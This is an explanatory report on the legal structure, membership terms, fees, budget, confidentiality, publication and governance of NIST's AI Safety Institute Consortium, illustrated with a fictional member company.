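# Structure, legal terms and funding of the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

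## What the consortium is and how an organisation joins

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) is a research partnership between the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and outside organisations, including AI developers, banks, universities, law firms and civil-society groups. NIST announced it in November 2023. Members work with NIST staff on ways to test and measure AI systems. An organisation joins by signing a standard research agreement. Under the agreement, NIST pays members nothing, and most members pay NIST $1,000 a year. NIST's reference copy, dated 15 December 2023 (the 2023 agreement), is the main public source for the terms. NIST sent members amendments in 2026, so any term in the 2023 agreement may have changed.

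NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. The NIST unit that originally housed it was first called the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

### Why NIST wanted partners

NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements, test methods and technical standards. It does not regulate AI, so it cannot license a model or inspect or fine the company that built it. Its best-known work on AI before the consortium, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations. The institute has no regulatory powers either. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025, SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed voluntary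 standards and voluntary agreements with AI developers among the institute's tasks.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST many new AI tasks. According to NIST (2023), these included a generative AI companion to the framework, guidance on watermarking AI-made content, benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems. The government announced the institute on 1 November, and NIST called for consortium members the next day. This was a lot of work for an agency of NIST's size. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* put its staff at about 3,400 and its total annual budget at just over $1.6 billion. In January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for $10 million to help set up the institute.

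NIST wrote in the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), that it wanted the consortium's "additional resources and capabilities" to meet the requirements of the executive order. It needed staff and money, but it also asked for models, data and products, which the companies that build AI systems have and a standards agency mostly lacks. NIST planned to use the consortium to exchange information, carry out shared research projects, and assess test systems and prototypes.

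### What kind of contract a CRADA is

Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Congress created CRADAs in 1986, and the rules for them are in 15 U.S.C. § 3710a. An agency may let the director of a government-run laboratory sign CRADAs with companies, foundations, non-profit organisations (including universities), state and local governments, other federal agencies and "other persons". Congress added territorial governments to this list in December 2024.

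Under the statutory definition, the government side may provide staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources, with or without reimbursement, but it may not give funds to a non-federal party. The outside party may provide funds as well as any of these resources. Both sides' contributions must go towards specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission.

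Money can therefore move only from the member to the laboratory. This is the clearest difference between a CRADA and a grant, under which an agency pays a recipient to do work of public value. Congress explicitly excluded procurement contracts, under which an agency buys goods or services for its own use, from the definition of a CRADA. It also excluded "cooperative agreements", which sound similar to CRADAs but are like grants in which the agency also takes a substantial part in the work. An organisation that joins the consortium is therefore not receiving an award from NIST or selling it anything.

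An advisory committee exists to advise an agency, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires it to have a charter, a balanced membership and meetings open to the public. The parties to a CRADA carry out research, and section 3710a has no rule about open meetings. In practice the two purposes overlap, since NIST also wanted the consortium for "informed dialogue", and a dialogue between an agency and the companies in its field will produce some advice. The public record reflects the legal difference. NIST promised in the 2023 notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but when the agency renamed the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

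### From letter to signature

Admission starts with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIST has published two for the consortium, on 2 November 2023 and 29 May 2026. In both, NIST invited organisations to apply by sending a letter of interest stating what they would contribute.

In 2023, NIST asked for the letter to include an address, a point of contact, the role the organisation would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST told applicants to leave out proprietary information, because it would not treat anything in a letter as proprietary. A company therefore has to describe an unreleased model or a private dataset in terms it would be willing to make public.

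The requirements in 2026 are the same as in 2023, and applicants can still send the letter by web form, by email or on paper. The current form asks for the organisation's legal name, the principal investigator (its main contact for research) and the project team. An applicant that has not yet picked a team may type "UNKNOWN". NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. The agency sought seventeen areas of expertise in 2023, but the application page of October 2026 lists eleven. The areas removed include AI safety, fairness and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the page now has "super intelligence" where the earlier text had "AI".

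NIST selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. The only conditions stated in the 2023 notice and on the current application page are that the letter is complete and that the organisation can contribute something useful; neither has a scoring scheme. NIST nevertheless kept some discretion over whom to admit. It would begin work once the letters covered "all the necessary components and capabilities", which implies some attention to the mix of members. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) also told applicants that they would hear whether NIST had selected or declined them.

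Section 3710a also requires a laboratory director to give special consideration to small businesses, and to consortia that include them, when deciding which CRADAs to sign. The director must also prefer businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture there any product that results from a joint invention. NIST mentioned neither duty in the 2023 notice, and it is hard to see how either would apply when applicants are taken in order of arrival.

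According to the notice for the first round, NIST would accept letters on an ongoing basis and start work no earlier than 4 December 2023, but the press release of the same day gave a deadline of 2 December. NIST in fact accepted letters up to 15 January 2024, then stopped taking new ones. It reopened admission, with no deadline, in a notice of 29 May 2026. NIST (2026) promised to review new applicants regularly, probably twice a year, and to begin the first review within 60 days.

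After selection, NIST screens and verifies every applicant under its "internal processes and procedures" before inviting it to sign, according to the *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026. The FAQs do not specify what those processes check for. An applicant that is early in the queue and has submitted a complete letter can therefore still fail on grounds it could not have known beforehand.

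The last step is signing the agreement, which must be done by someone with authority to legally bind the organisation. The principal investigator may sign only with that authority, which principal investigators at universities and large companies often lack. Once the agreement is in force, the organisation is a member, or "Collaborator" in the 2023 agreement.

An organisation's membership does not automatically cover its employees. The CRADA must name everyone who takes part, including people who help only informally or briefly and those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. To add someone, the organisation needs an amendment, and the new person cannot take part until NIST has returned the fully signed copy. This constrains companies that move engineers between projects every few weeks, but it gives NIST a definite list of the people working under the agreement's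 terms.

### Certifications and the end date

The 2023 agreement also requires an organisation to certify its position on two matters, foreign ownership and federal funding for related work.

The certification on ownership stems from the statute. When a foreign company or government controls an applicant, the laboratory director must consider, as appropriate, whether the foreign government lets US organisations enter into similar research and licensing agreements. This reciprocity test is not a ban on foreign-controlled applicants. NIST encourages organisations outside the United States to apply, and its member list of October 2026 includes the University of Genova and an institute of Queen Mary University of London.

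NIST also has an interest in knowing at the outset about related federal funding, because a federal grant or contract usually has its own rules on who owns an invention and what rights the government has in it. If a member's staff do the same research under a grant and under the CRADA, both sets of rules may apply to the same result.

The 2023 agreement ends on 15 January 2029, regardless of when a member signs. An organisation that signed in January 2024 got five years, while one that signs in January 2027 would get two, unless the 2026 amendments have moved the end date. A common end date suits a joint programme because early members' contracts don't expire partway through it. It also makes membership worth less to organisations that join late, which go through the same screening and paperwork for a shorter term.

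### Who signs something else

Some organisations cannot legally sign a CRADA. In both notices, NIST says it may admit them, at its discretion, under a separate agreement. Foreign governments, which are not on the statute's list of permitted parties, also sign a different agreement.

Federal agencies are on the list of permitted parties, but the statute defines a CRADA as an agreement with at least one non-federal party, so a contract between NIST and one other agency would not seem to qualify on its own. Few agencies have joined. The first member list (NIST, 2024) included the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run the large public health insurance programmes. The only federal agency on the October 2026 list is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. State governments do not raise the same legal problem, and the technology departments of California and Kansas were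 among the first members.

Individuals cannot join by themselves. The statute's phrase "other persons" looks broad enough to include them, so excluding them seems to be NIST's choice. An independent researcher can take part only through an employer or other legal entity that is willing to sign an agreement and name the researcher in it.

### How many have joined

NIST received over 600 letters of interest between 2 November 2023 and 15 January 2024. When the consortium launched on 8 February 2024, NIST (2024) reported more than 200 members, and its published list had about 225 entries, five of them marked as provisional. Roughly one letter in three had led to a place by then. NIST was still telling applicants with letters on file that they remained eligible, so not all of the others had been refused. The consortium kept growing, and by spring 2026 NIST gave the total as more than 280 members.

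The current list is much shorter. As of 20 October 2026 it had 190 entries, but the number of members is slightly lower because Duquesne University and two State University of New York campuses each appear under more than one heading. Accenture, AMD, Databricks, Hugging Face and the State of California were on the 2024 list but are no longer listed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI remain, and new names include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and SpaceXAI, the company behind the xAI models.

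NIST has not explained the fall. The most likely reason is that some members did not sign an amendment in 2026. Existing members did not have to apply again, but NIST required them to sign the amendment to accept the changes to the consortium. Organisations that declined, or whose contact had left and never saw the draft, may no longer be members. Some agreements may already have lapsed, because NIST wrote in July that it had sent drafts to the original members "with active CRADAs".

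The outcome of the 2026 admission round is even harder to determine, because the October list does not show when each member joined. Organisations missing from the February 2024 list, such as Boeing and Oracle, may have signed in summer 2026 or at any earlier point in the two and a half years after February 2024.

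## Who pays, and what members contribute

Each member pays an annual fee and the cost of the staff it assigns to the work, and NIST reimburses neither. NIST may hire contractors for part of the consortium's programme, so federal money can still reach outside researchers who work on it.

### The ban on paying members

Under article 3.3 of the 2023 agreement, members may contribute funds to NIST, but NIST may not fund members. The ban on funding members follows from the definition of a CRADA in 15 U.S.C. 3710a, so NIST could not waive it for a university or a small charity. A contract that paid them would no longer be a CRADA, and NIST would need another legal authority to sign it.

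Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory may use members' money to hire people for the joint work without counting them towards the agency's limits on full-time staff. This could make the money especially useful to an agency that has a budget but no free posts.

### How federal money can reach outside bodies

Under article 3.4 of the 2023 agreement, NIST may fund outside contractors to carry out part of the research. Members contribute their own resources, so a contractor paid by NIST could work on the same test method as a member that pays NIST $1,000 a year.

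It is less clear whether a member could also receive a grant or contract from NIST. Section 3710a bars payment under the CRADA but leaves an agency's other legal powers intact. It therefore seems that NIST could make a separate award to a member, subject to the ordinary rules for such awards. That would also explain why applicants have to certify whether they receive federal funding for related work.

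In December 2023, before the consortium had started work, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director with concerns about awards for outside AI safety research that the agency planned to make through the institute. They objected that NIST had not publicly announced the funding or explained how it would choose the recipients. They also doubted the quality of much AI safety research and wanted NIST to hold it to the same scientific standards as other federally funded work.

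The letter was about the institute's awards, not the consortium's membership terms, but its main complaint also applies to contractors under article 3.4. NIST announces openings for members in the Federal Register and takes applicants in order of arrival. It has much more discretion over whom to pay, and outsiders can judge those choices only if NIST publishes its criteria.

The senators who asked for $10 million for the institute in January 2024 expected some of it to fund research with outside partners. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024), they understood that NIST would use the money to hire staff, speed up work on testing environments and "fund joint research partnerships".

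### The annual fee

Under the 2023 agreement, the first $1,000 is due on signature and later payments are due on 15 January of each year. A federal agency may instead make an in-kind contribution, such as staff time or computing, if NIST agrees. Other members must pay the $1,000 even if they also lend the consortium models or staff.

An organisation that signed in February 2024 would pay then and each January from 2025 to 2028, for a total of $5,000. The 2023 agreement ends on the next due date, 15 January 2029.

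The fee raises very little money for NIST. If all 280 members paid in cash, it would bring in $280,000 a year, roughly enough to employ one or two technical specialists. The October 2026 member list has 190 entries, which would bring in at most $190,000 a year. Any federal agency that contributes in kind would lower these totals slightly.

It is uncertain whether the 2026 amendments kept the fee. In its July 2026 FAQs, NIST explained how members should correct errors in the draft amendment, change their project team and describe their membership in public, but did not mention a fee. This is weak evidence that NIST dropped the fee, because existing members would not need to be told about a term that had stayed the same. New applicants may not learn the price until late in the process, since NIST makes the current agreement template available to "qualifying applicants".

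### What each side brings

The 2023 agreement allows members to contribute staff expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure and space for meetings. NIST contributes staff, hardware and software. Members must contribute something useful, but the agreement sets no minimum amount of computing or data. An AI developer could meet the condition by offering access to an unreleased model, or a law firm by sending one person who knows how courts treat expert evidence.

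Under the plans for 2026, members will mainly contribute expertise. NIST is preparing six task groups. One will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that private standards bodies can then develop. Another will produce templates for documenting datasets, models and tests, and a third will collect views on the gaps in evaluation science. A member can do most of this work with a few knowledgeable people and a shared document. Two other groups look more demanding. One will build tools for assessing the risks of AI systems, and the other will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on weaknesses of language models such as leaking sensitive information. NIST has not announced a minimum contribution, even for these two groups.

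Ownership is harder to settle for hardware and data than for staff time or model access. Staff time leaves nothing to return, and a company that gives access to a model over the internet can keep the model on its own servers and end access later. Section 3710a allows a laboratory to "accept, retain, and use" property from its partner and to provide property in return. It has detailed rules on who owns an invention, but none on who owns a server or dataset that a partner brought to the work. The parties have to settle by contract who keeps it, who else may use it and what happens to it at the end. These terms matter most for data, because a dataset is returned only when every copy has been deleted.

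There is little public information about what members have contributed. NIST's July 2026 FAQs list the kinds of contribution it accepts, but no actual contributions. The best-documented access to advanced models came through agreements outside the consortium, which Anthropic and OpenAI each signed with the institute in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release. NIST could at least publish what members offered to contribute without breaching confidentiality, because it told applicants in 2023 that it would treat nothing in their letters of interest as proprietary.

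### The institute's budget

Congress has given the institute its own funding, which is small for a national programme but far larger than the consortium's fees. The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal year 2024 ran from October 2023 to September 2024.

For fiscal year 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the institute, the sum the senators had requested. For 2025, it passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that largely carries over the previous year's funding. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists $857.2 million for the agency's laboratory programmes in both years.

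The 2026 spending law was more specific. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that Congress issued with it, which directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work. Up to $10 million of this is for expanding NIST's AI efforts through the institute, so NIST could spend less than that through the institute and still follow the instruction. But in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress who wanted more money for the agency described the $10 million simply as "allocated" to the institute.

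NIST's overall budget for 2026 is also less generous than it looks. Federal Budget IQ reports that the agency's main research account grew by $392 million, to about $1.2 billion. But NIST's breakdown shows that $405.3 million of the account was for projects that members of Congress had requested, many of them outside the agency. Funding for the laboratory programmes fell by $13.3 million, to $843.9 million. NIST planned to protect its work on critical and emerging technologies and spread the cut across other areas, which probably spared AI.

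For 2027, the House letter asked for NIST's AI work to be fully funded. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* describes a bill that would cut total spending across the agencies it covers, which include NIST, the Justice Department and NASA, by $670 million from the 2026 level. White House science director Michael Kratsios nevertheless told a House committee that NIST's AI evaluation work would benefit from more resources, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. He pointed to the difficulty of recruiting AI experts into government.

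None of these sums is a budget for the consortium. The congressional instruction for 2026 covers the institute and NIST's AI research in general, and Congress left NIST to decide how much to spend on running the consortium. Since the consortium no longer carries the institute's name, its costs may well come out of the wider $55 million. Fees from 280 members would equal 2.8 per cent of the $10 million ceiling for the institute. The consortium's financial value to NIST must therefore come almost entirely from members' in-kind contributions, and nobody has published an estimate of what those are worth.

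### What other consortia charge

A fee of $1,000 is low for a NIST consortium. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) set the fee for a consortium on 3D-printed construction at no less than $10,000 a year. NIST's Genome Editing Consortium, which develops ways to measure changes to DNA, has charged $25,000 a year since January 2026, as announced in the Federal Register's *NIST Consortium for Advancement of Genome Editing* (2024). Members of either consortium may make an in-kind contribution of equal value instead, so a laboratory with useful equipment but little cash can join without paying a fee, though someone has to put a price on what it provides.

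Members of the genome editing consortium pay a higher fee, but the benefits are clearer. NIST offers each member institution a seat on the steering committee and access to the consortium's tools before the public, and a company that sells gene-editing products can estimate what both are worth.

In 2016 NIST set up a consortium for makers of the tiny particles used to calibrate flow cytometers, instruments that count and sort cells. According to the Federal Register's *Flow Cytometry Quantitation Consortium* (2016), participants paid no membership fee and could ask NIST for reports on measurements of their own particles. Members of the AI consortium are unlikely to get a similar service, because NIST states that it does not evaluate commercial products there.

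NIST can ask consortium members for work instead of money, as with a food-testing consortium announced in the same week of May 2026 as the new round of AI admissions. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions no fee, but every member must contribute at least one of three things: laboratory testing, food samples, or the perspective of an industry or community. A trade association with no laboratory can therefore join by offering its perspective, much as organisations can join the AI consortium by offering only expertise.

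The Department of Energy has raised far more from technology companies for its Genesis Mission Consortium, set up in February 2026 to support the use of AI in science. By July, partners had committed over $800 million, which the Department of Energy (2026) said included computing, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. In October the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The three account for about 70 per cent of the total.

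At $280,000 a year, the AI consortium's fees would take more than 8,000 years to match that sum. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares cash with goods and leaves out NIST members' in-kind contributions. Companies also tend to value computing credits at the customer price, which can be well above their cost of supplying the computing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI support both consortia. AMD pledged half a billion dollars to Genesis in October but was not on NIST's member list that month.

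The difference may depend more on what the companies get in return than on their goodwill. The Energy Department's programme gives scientists access to the companies' chips and models, and those scientists may become customers. It also offers grants. Wilkinson reported that large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a private-sector partner, and that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 awards. NIST's consortium works on tests and standards that could make a company's products look worse, and its members receive no money.

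### Whether unpaid membership favours rich organisations

The usual worry about unpaid work on standards is that organisations with staff to spare end up writing the standards. The fee is a small part of this problem. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year and spends one day a week on the consortium, the employer contributes $40,000 of work a year, or forty times the fee. A large AI developer can absorb that cost and may recover it if the resulting test suits its products. A civil-society group with five employees would give up a fifth of one person's time and have no product to sell, so it may join but rarely attend.

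Raising the fee would make this worse. At the genome consortium's rate of $25,000, 280 members would bring in $7 million, but many of the smaller ones would leave. NIST would also come to depend on the companies whose systems it wants to measure, since $7 million is more than two-thirds of the maximum Congress allowed for the institute in 2026. A $1,000 fee lets small organisations join and is too low to buy anyone influence. Abolishing it would help a few very small members but would not free up anyone's time.

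Paying small organisations to take part would address the problem more directly, but NIST cannot do so under the CRADA. Section 3710a gives small businesses special consideration when a laboratory chooses its partners, but does not cover their costs. NIST could try separate grants or contracts for universities and non-profits that do a substantial share of the work. These awards would need the public notice and open selection criteria that the House science committee's leaders found missing in 2023, and NIST would have to fund them from a budget that already makes it hard to attract AI experts.

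## Confidentiality, publication, inventions and liability

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional company that sells AI software to chemical laboratories, joins the consortium. It has written 2,000 questions that test whether an AI model gives safe advice about hazardous chemicals, and it brings them to a working group (a team of members and NIST staff assigned one part of the research plan). Larkfield wants to keep the questions secret because, if developers used them for training, a high score would show only that a model had been trained on the answers.

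Under the 2023 agreement, NIST would protect the questions fairly well. In return, Larkfield would give up control over when it publishes its results and over patents on any inventions from the work.

### Confidential material

Articles 4.1 and 4.2 cover proprietary information, meaning confidential scientific, business or financial information that a member developed wholly at private expense. The member must mark the information as proprietary when handing it over. Information developed partly with federal grant money does not qualify, even if the member kept it confidential.

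NIST promises only its "best efforts" to keep marked material secret, so it would probably not have broken the agreement if a hacker stole the questions despite sensible precautions. NIST may also share the questions within the federal government, but not with other members. A member that wants to see them needs its own agreement with Larkfield, so in a working group of twelve, Larkfield might have to negotiate eleven agreements. It would be simpler for NIST staff to run the test and give the group only the scores.

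NIST's promise of confidentiality has exceptions, and the most important is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A marked test set that NIST has promised to protect fits this description well, but an unmarked one would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

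A firmer rule, in section 3710a of the U.S. Code, forbids the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that a laboratory obtains from its CRADA partner. The ban has no time limit and applies no matter who paid for the information, so it could protect the test set half funded by a grant, which the agreement leaves out. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority also risk dismissal and up to a year in prison.

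Unlike the agreement, the statute does not mention scientific information. If a university wrote similar questions purely for research, NIST's promise of secrecy might cover them, but section 3710a might not. This matters because a contractual promise cannot override the Freedom of Information Act.

Neither protection applies to letters of interest, which NIST never treats as proprietary. The statutory ban covers only information from a party "participating in" a CRADA, and an applicant has not yet signed one.

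NIST uses a different contract when companies lend it software for ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* lets the agency use a company's proprietary software and data only for the research project named in the contract. It classes the software's replies to NIST's test users as "Non-Proprietary Data", so the company knows in advance that NIST will not keep them secret. This division would suit Larkfield less well, because a model's reply often reveals the question.

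### When members may publish

Suppose NIST now runs Larkfield's questions on five models. Under articles 4.4 and 4.5, Larkfield and NIST exchange their results, and Larkfield must not share them with non-members. NIST combines them with other members' results into the Collective Results, gives members 30 days to review the text, and publishes it. Larkfield may publish its own paper only after NIST has published the Collective Results.

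The review lets Larkfield check that the text does not reproduce its questions, and the embargo stops a member from releasing only the results that make its product look good. But the 2023 agreement sets no deadline for NIST, so Larkfield must wait as long as the agency takes, even if the developers have replaced all five models by then.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute had no permanent leader and "has stopped publishing its research". This is only indirect evidence about the embargo, because NIST could publish the Collective Results without the institute. But it shows that publication can stop for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

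A freedom-of-information request might not get the results out any sooner. Section 3710a lets a laboratory director withhold results for up to five years after the work produces them, if they would have been trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the partner. NIST could hold back a result produced in June 2027 until June 2032, more than three years after the 2023 agreement ends. The agency can extend the protection to 30 years in total for information that needs longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. NIST intends to publish the consortium's results, so it has little reason to use these powers.

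An open-ended embargo is hardest on universities, because their students and junior staff need publications for their careers. It may also affect the legal status of the universities' research. In a report on publication restrictions, COGR, an association of US research universities, cites a presidential directive from the 1980s that defines fundamental research as work whose results are "published and shared broadly". The directive generally bars restrictions on reporting federally funded, unclassified research of this kind. However, consortium members get no money from NIST, so a university that pays for its own part of the work may not be able to rely on the directive.

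Fundamental research is also exempt from many export controls, the rules on sharing sensitive technology with foreign countries and foreign nationals. COGR (2025) warned that the exemption often ends once open academic research turns into proprietary development. A university might then need a licence before a foreign student could work with controlled technology. The export rules allow a temporary delay while a sponsor checks a paper for proprietary information, so the 30-day review should not endanger the exemption. An open-ended delay is harder to fit within it. Much AI testing involves no controlled technology, but a project on hazardous chemicals might. Clause 7.6 of the 2023 agreement covers export controls.

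No university seems to have objected publicly to the embargo, and NIST has not publicly defended it. NIST lists Carnegie Mellon University and Baylor College of Medicine as members, so some research universities found the terms acceptable. Others may have objected privately or not applied.

### Inventions and the public domain

Suppose next that a Larkfield engineer and a NIST scientist invent a better way to score the models' answers. Article 5.1 of the 2023 agreement puts everything invented in the joint work into the public domain. Anyone, including Larkfield's competitors and companies outside the consortium, may use the scoring method for free. Larkfield wrote its 2,000 questions before it joined, so the rule should not apply to them.

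The usual CRADA terms are much more generous to the partner. Under the U.S. Code, when a laboratory employee makes or helps to make an invention, the laboratory must ensure that the partner can choose an exclusive licence for a field of use agreed in advance. For example, Larkfield might ask for the exclusive right to use the scoring method in software for chemical laboratories. If there are several partners, the laboratory must offer them rights that together amount to such a licence. If only the partner's employees made the invention, the partner may keep ownership, normally in exchange for giving the government a free licence to use it.

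Members of the consortium decline the licence option when they sign. They also dedicate their own inventions to the public, giving up the ownership that the statute would have let them keep. This is probably lawful, since the statute requires NIST to ensure that partners have an option, which they can decline. But an organisation that wants the licence cannot join on the 2023 terms.

The rule avoids a great deal of negotiation, because NIST would otherwise have to work out which of the 280 members contributed each part of a test and then divide up the exclusive rights. A common test is also useful because everyone can run it and compare the results, so a patent would be especially harmful here. Its holder could charge for the test or refuse to let a competitor use it.

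It also makes one of the statute's safeguards unnecessary. When a laboratory grants an exclusive licence, the government can require the holder to license others in exceptional circumstances, for example to meet health or safety needs, but it doesn't need that power when the invention is free for anyone to use. However, the statute's preference for manufacturing in the United States has much less effect, because a foreign company that never joined the consortium can build on the invention anywhere.

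Companies that sell AI tests have the most to lose, because a scoring method could be their product. Larkfield, which earns its money from laboratory software, might gladly give one away. A testing company could protect itself by filing its patents before joining and keeping its best unpatented ideas from the working group, but this would make it a less useful member. A university that earns money from licences might do the same. Amazon, Apple and Boeing have joined nonetheless, as has Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating AI models, but membership alone does not show how much of their best work they contribute.

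Public release can also ruin a test. If the working group wrote 500 new questions and put them in the public domain, developers could train models on them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests and training data, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale developed its new chemistry benchmark under its own CRADA with NIST and did not release the data publicly.

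### National-security testing

Article 4.6 excludes national-security testing of specific models from the consortium's work. Larkfield's group could study how to measure whether AI models help people make chemical weapons, but it could not test a particular company's model for this.

In July 2026, NIST planned to restart the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security. The group's stated purpose is to share approaches to measurement and evaluation, which is compatible with article 4.6. The exclusion makes sense for a consortium with so many members, some of them foreign universities or direct competitors of the company whose model is being tested. Results that show how to get dangerous help from a model also don't suit an agreement designed to end in publication.

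The 2026 amendments may have changed article 4.6. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that the May 2026 notice left the requirements for classified or national-security work to be set after the renamed consortium's launch. This leaves room for such work inside the consortium.

So far, NIST has handled the testing of specific models through separate agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, both memoranda of understanding that set a framework for cooperation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced access to the companies' models and joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

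In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the most recent agreements with model developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that the institute had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A company would be unlikely to offer a model without safeguards to a working group that included its competitors.

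Scale's CRADA, announced in February 2025, shows what a separate agreement can offer a company like Larkfield. FedScoop reported that the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale released the resulting benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, with 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half of the questions accurately, while the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale published these findings under its own name, and the questions stayed private.

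Another separate agreement could eventually make it easier to share confidential material. In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced research with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data held by different organisations. The research aims to allow rigorous evaluation of AI systems even when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. If the methods work, Larkfield could let NIST score a model on Larkfield's questions without giving the agency or the model's developer a copy of them. Larkfield would then have much less need for NIST's "best efforts" or for eleven agreements with other members.

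### Liability and whistleblowing

The 2023 agreement also includes an indemnity, a member's promise to cover certain government losses. If another company sued the government, alleging that Larkfield had copied its test questions, and the claim fell within the indemnity, Larkfield could have to pay the government's costs. The amount has no obvious connection to the $1,000 annual fee, and a small non-profit could find it far harder to pay than a large AI developer would.

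Federal agencies that join are exempt. The Antideficiency Act generally bars them from making open-ended promises to pay money that Congress has not provided. Many state universities face similar limits under state law, and their lawyers often try to narrow indemnity clauses before the university signs. Two State University of New York campuses are members, so these limits don't always prevent a state university from joining.

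The agreement also limits damages. This may reassure a member worried about an expensive claim over a faulty test, but the same kind of limit can hurt a member that suffers a loss. If a NIST employee carelessly posted Larkfield's questions online, the company would first have to show that the agency had failed to use its best efforts. Even then, it might not recover the full value of the test set, which would now be useless. Larkfield can best protect itself by limiting how many questions it shares.

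A whistleblower clause keeps the agreement's secrecy terms from blocking lawful reports of wrongdoing. A Larkfield employee who believed that someone in the working group was falsifying results could take the evidence to the proper authorities despite the embargo. Going to a newspaper would be riskier, because whistleblower protections usually depend on whom the whistleblower tells.

### What members may say in public

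Members also accept limits on how they describe the consortium. The 2023 agreement supplied an approved statement that described the work as a new measurement science to promote trustworthy AI and its responsible use. It included a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product or service used there. The 2026 amendment keeps the disclaimer but changes the stated purpose to promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

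Without the disclaimer, Larkfield could advertise its software as the work of a NIST partner and let customers assume that the agency had approved it.

NIST's July 2026 guidance goes much further. It gives the approved statement in full and adds, "Any further public statements should not be made." NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members that go beyond the wording, but does not specify the action. The guidance also addresses whether a member may write on LinkedIn that it is excited to have joined, and read literally, the answer is no. Members may reshare announcements about NIST's AI work on social media only if NIST published them first.

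A member that plans an opinion piece or other external article should send the draft to the consortium's staff, who review it and clear it with the agency's public affairs office. The guidance does not limit this to articles about the consortium, although that is probably what NIST means. It also gives no deadline for a decision or grounds for refusal.

This is a mild inconvenience for a software company, but a serious restriction for the civil-society groups and policy institutes among the members, whose work includes public criticism of government. If one of them thought a working group was designing a weak test, it could complain inside the consortium, but it would have to show the agency it was criticising any newspaper article making the same point before publication.

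## How NIST directs the work and changes the terms

NIST decides which part of the research each member works on and can change the agreement members have signed. A member that disagrees can argue its case but must ultimately accept the decision or leave. Since the change of administration in January 2025, NIST has revised the terms at least twice, both times to follow White House policy on AI.

### From a member's preference to NIST's decision

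Articles 3.3, 3.6 and 3.7 of the 2023 agreement set out how the work is divided. Members tell NIST which working groups they would prefer, and NIST makes the assignments. Steering committees advise on the work. The Consortium Manager, a NIST official, has "final authority in all decisions".

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional chemistry-software company, asks to work on evaluations, but NIST needs more people for red teaming. The manager could assign Larkfield to red teaming instead. A steering committee could recommend a different assignment, but the manager could reject that advice, and the other members could not outvote the manager.

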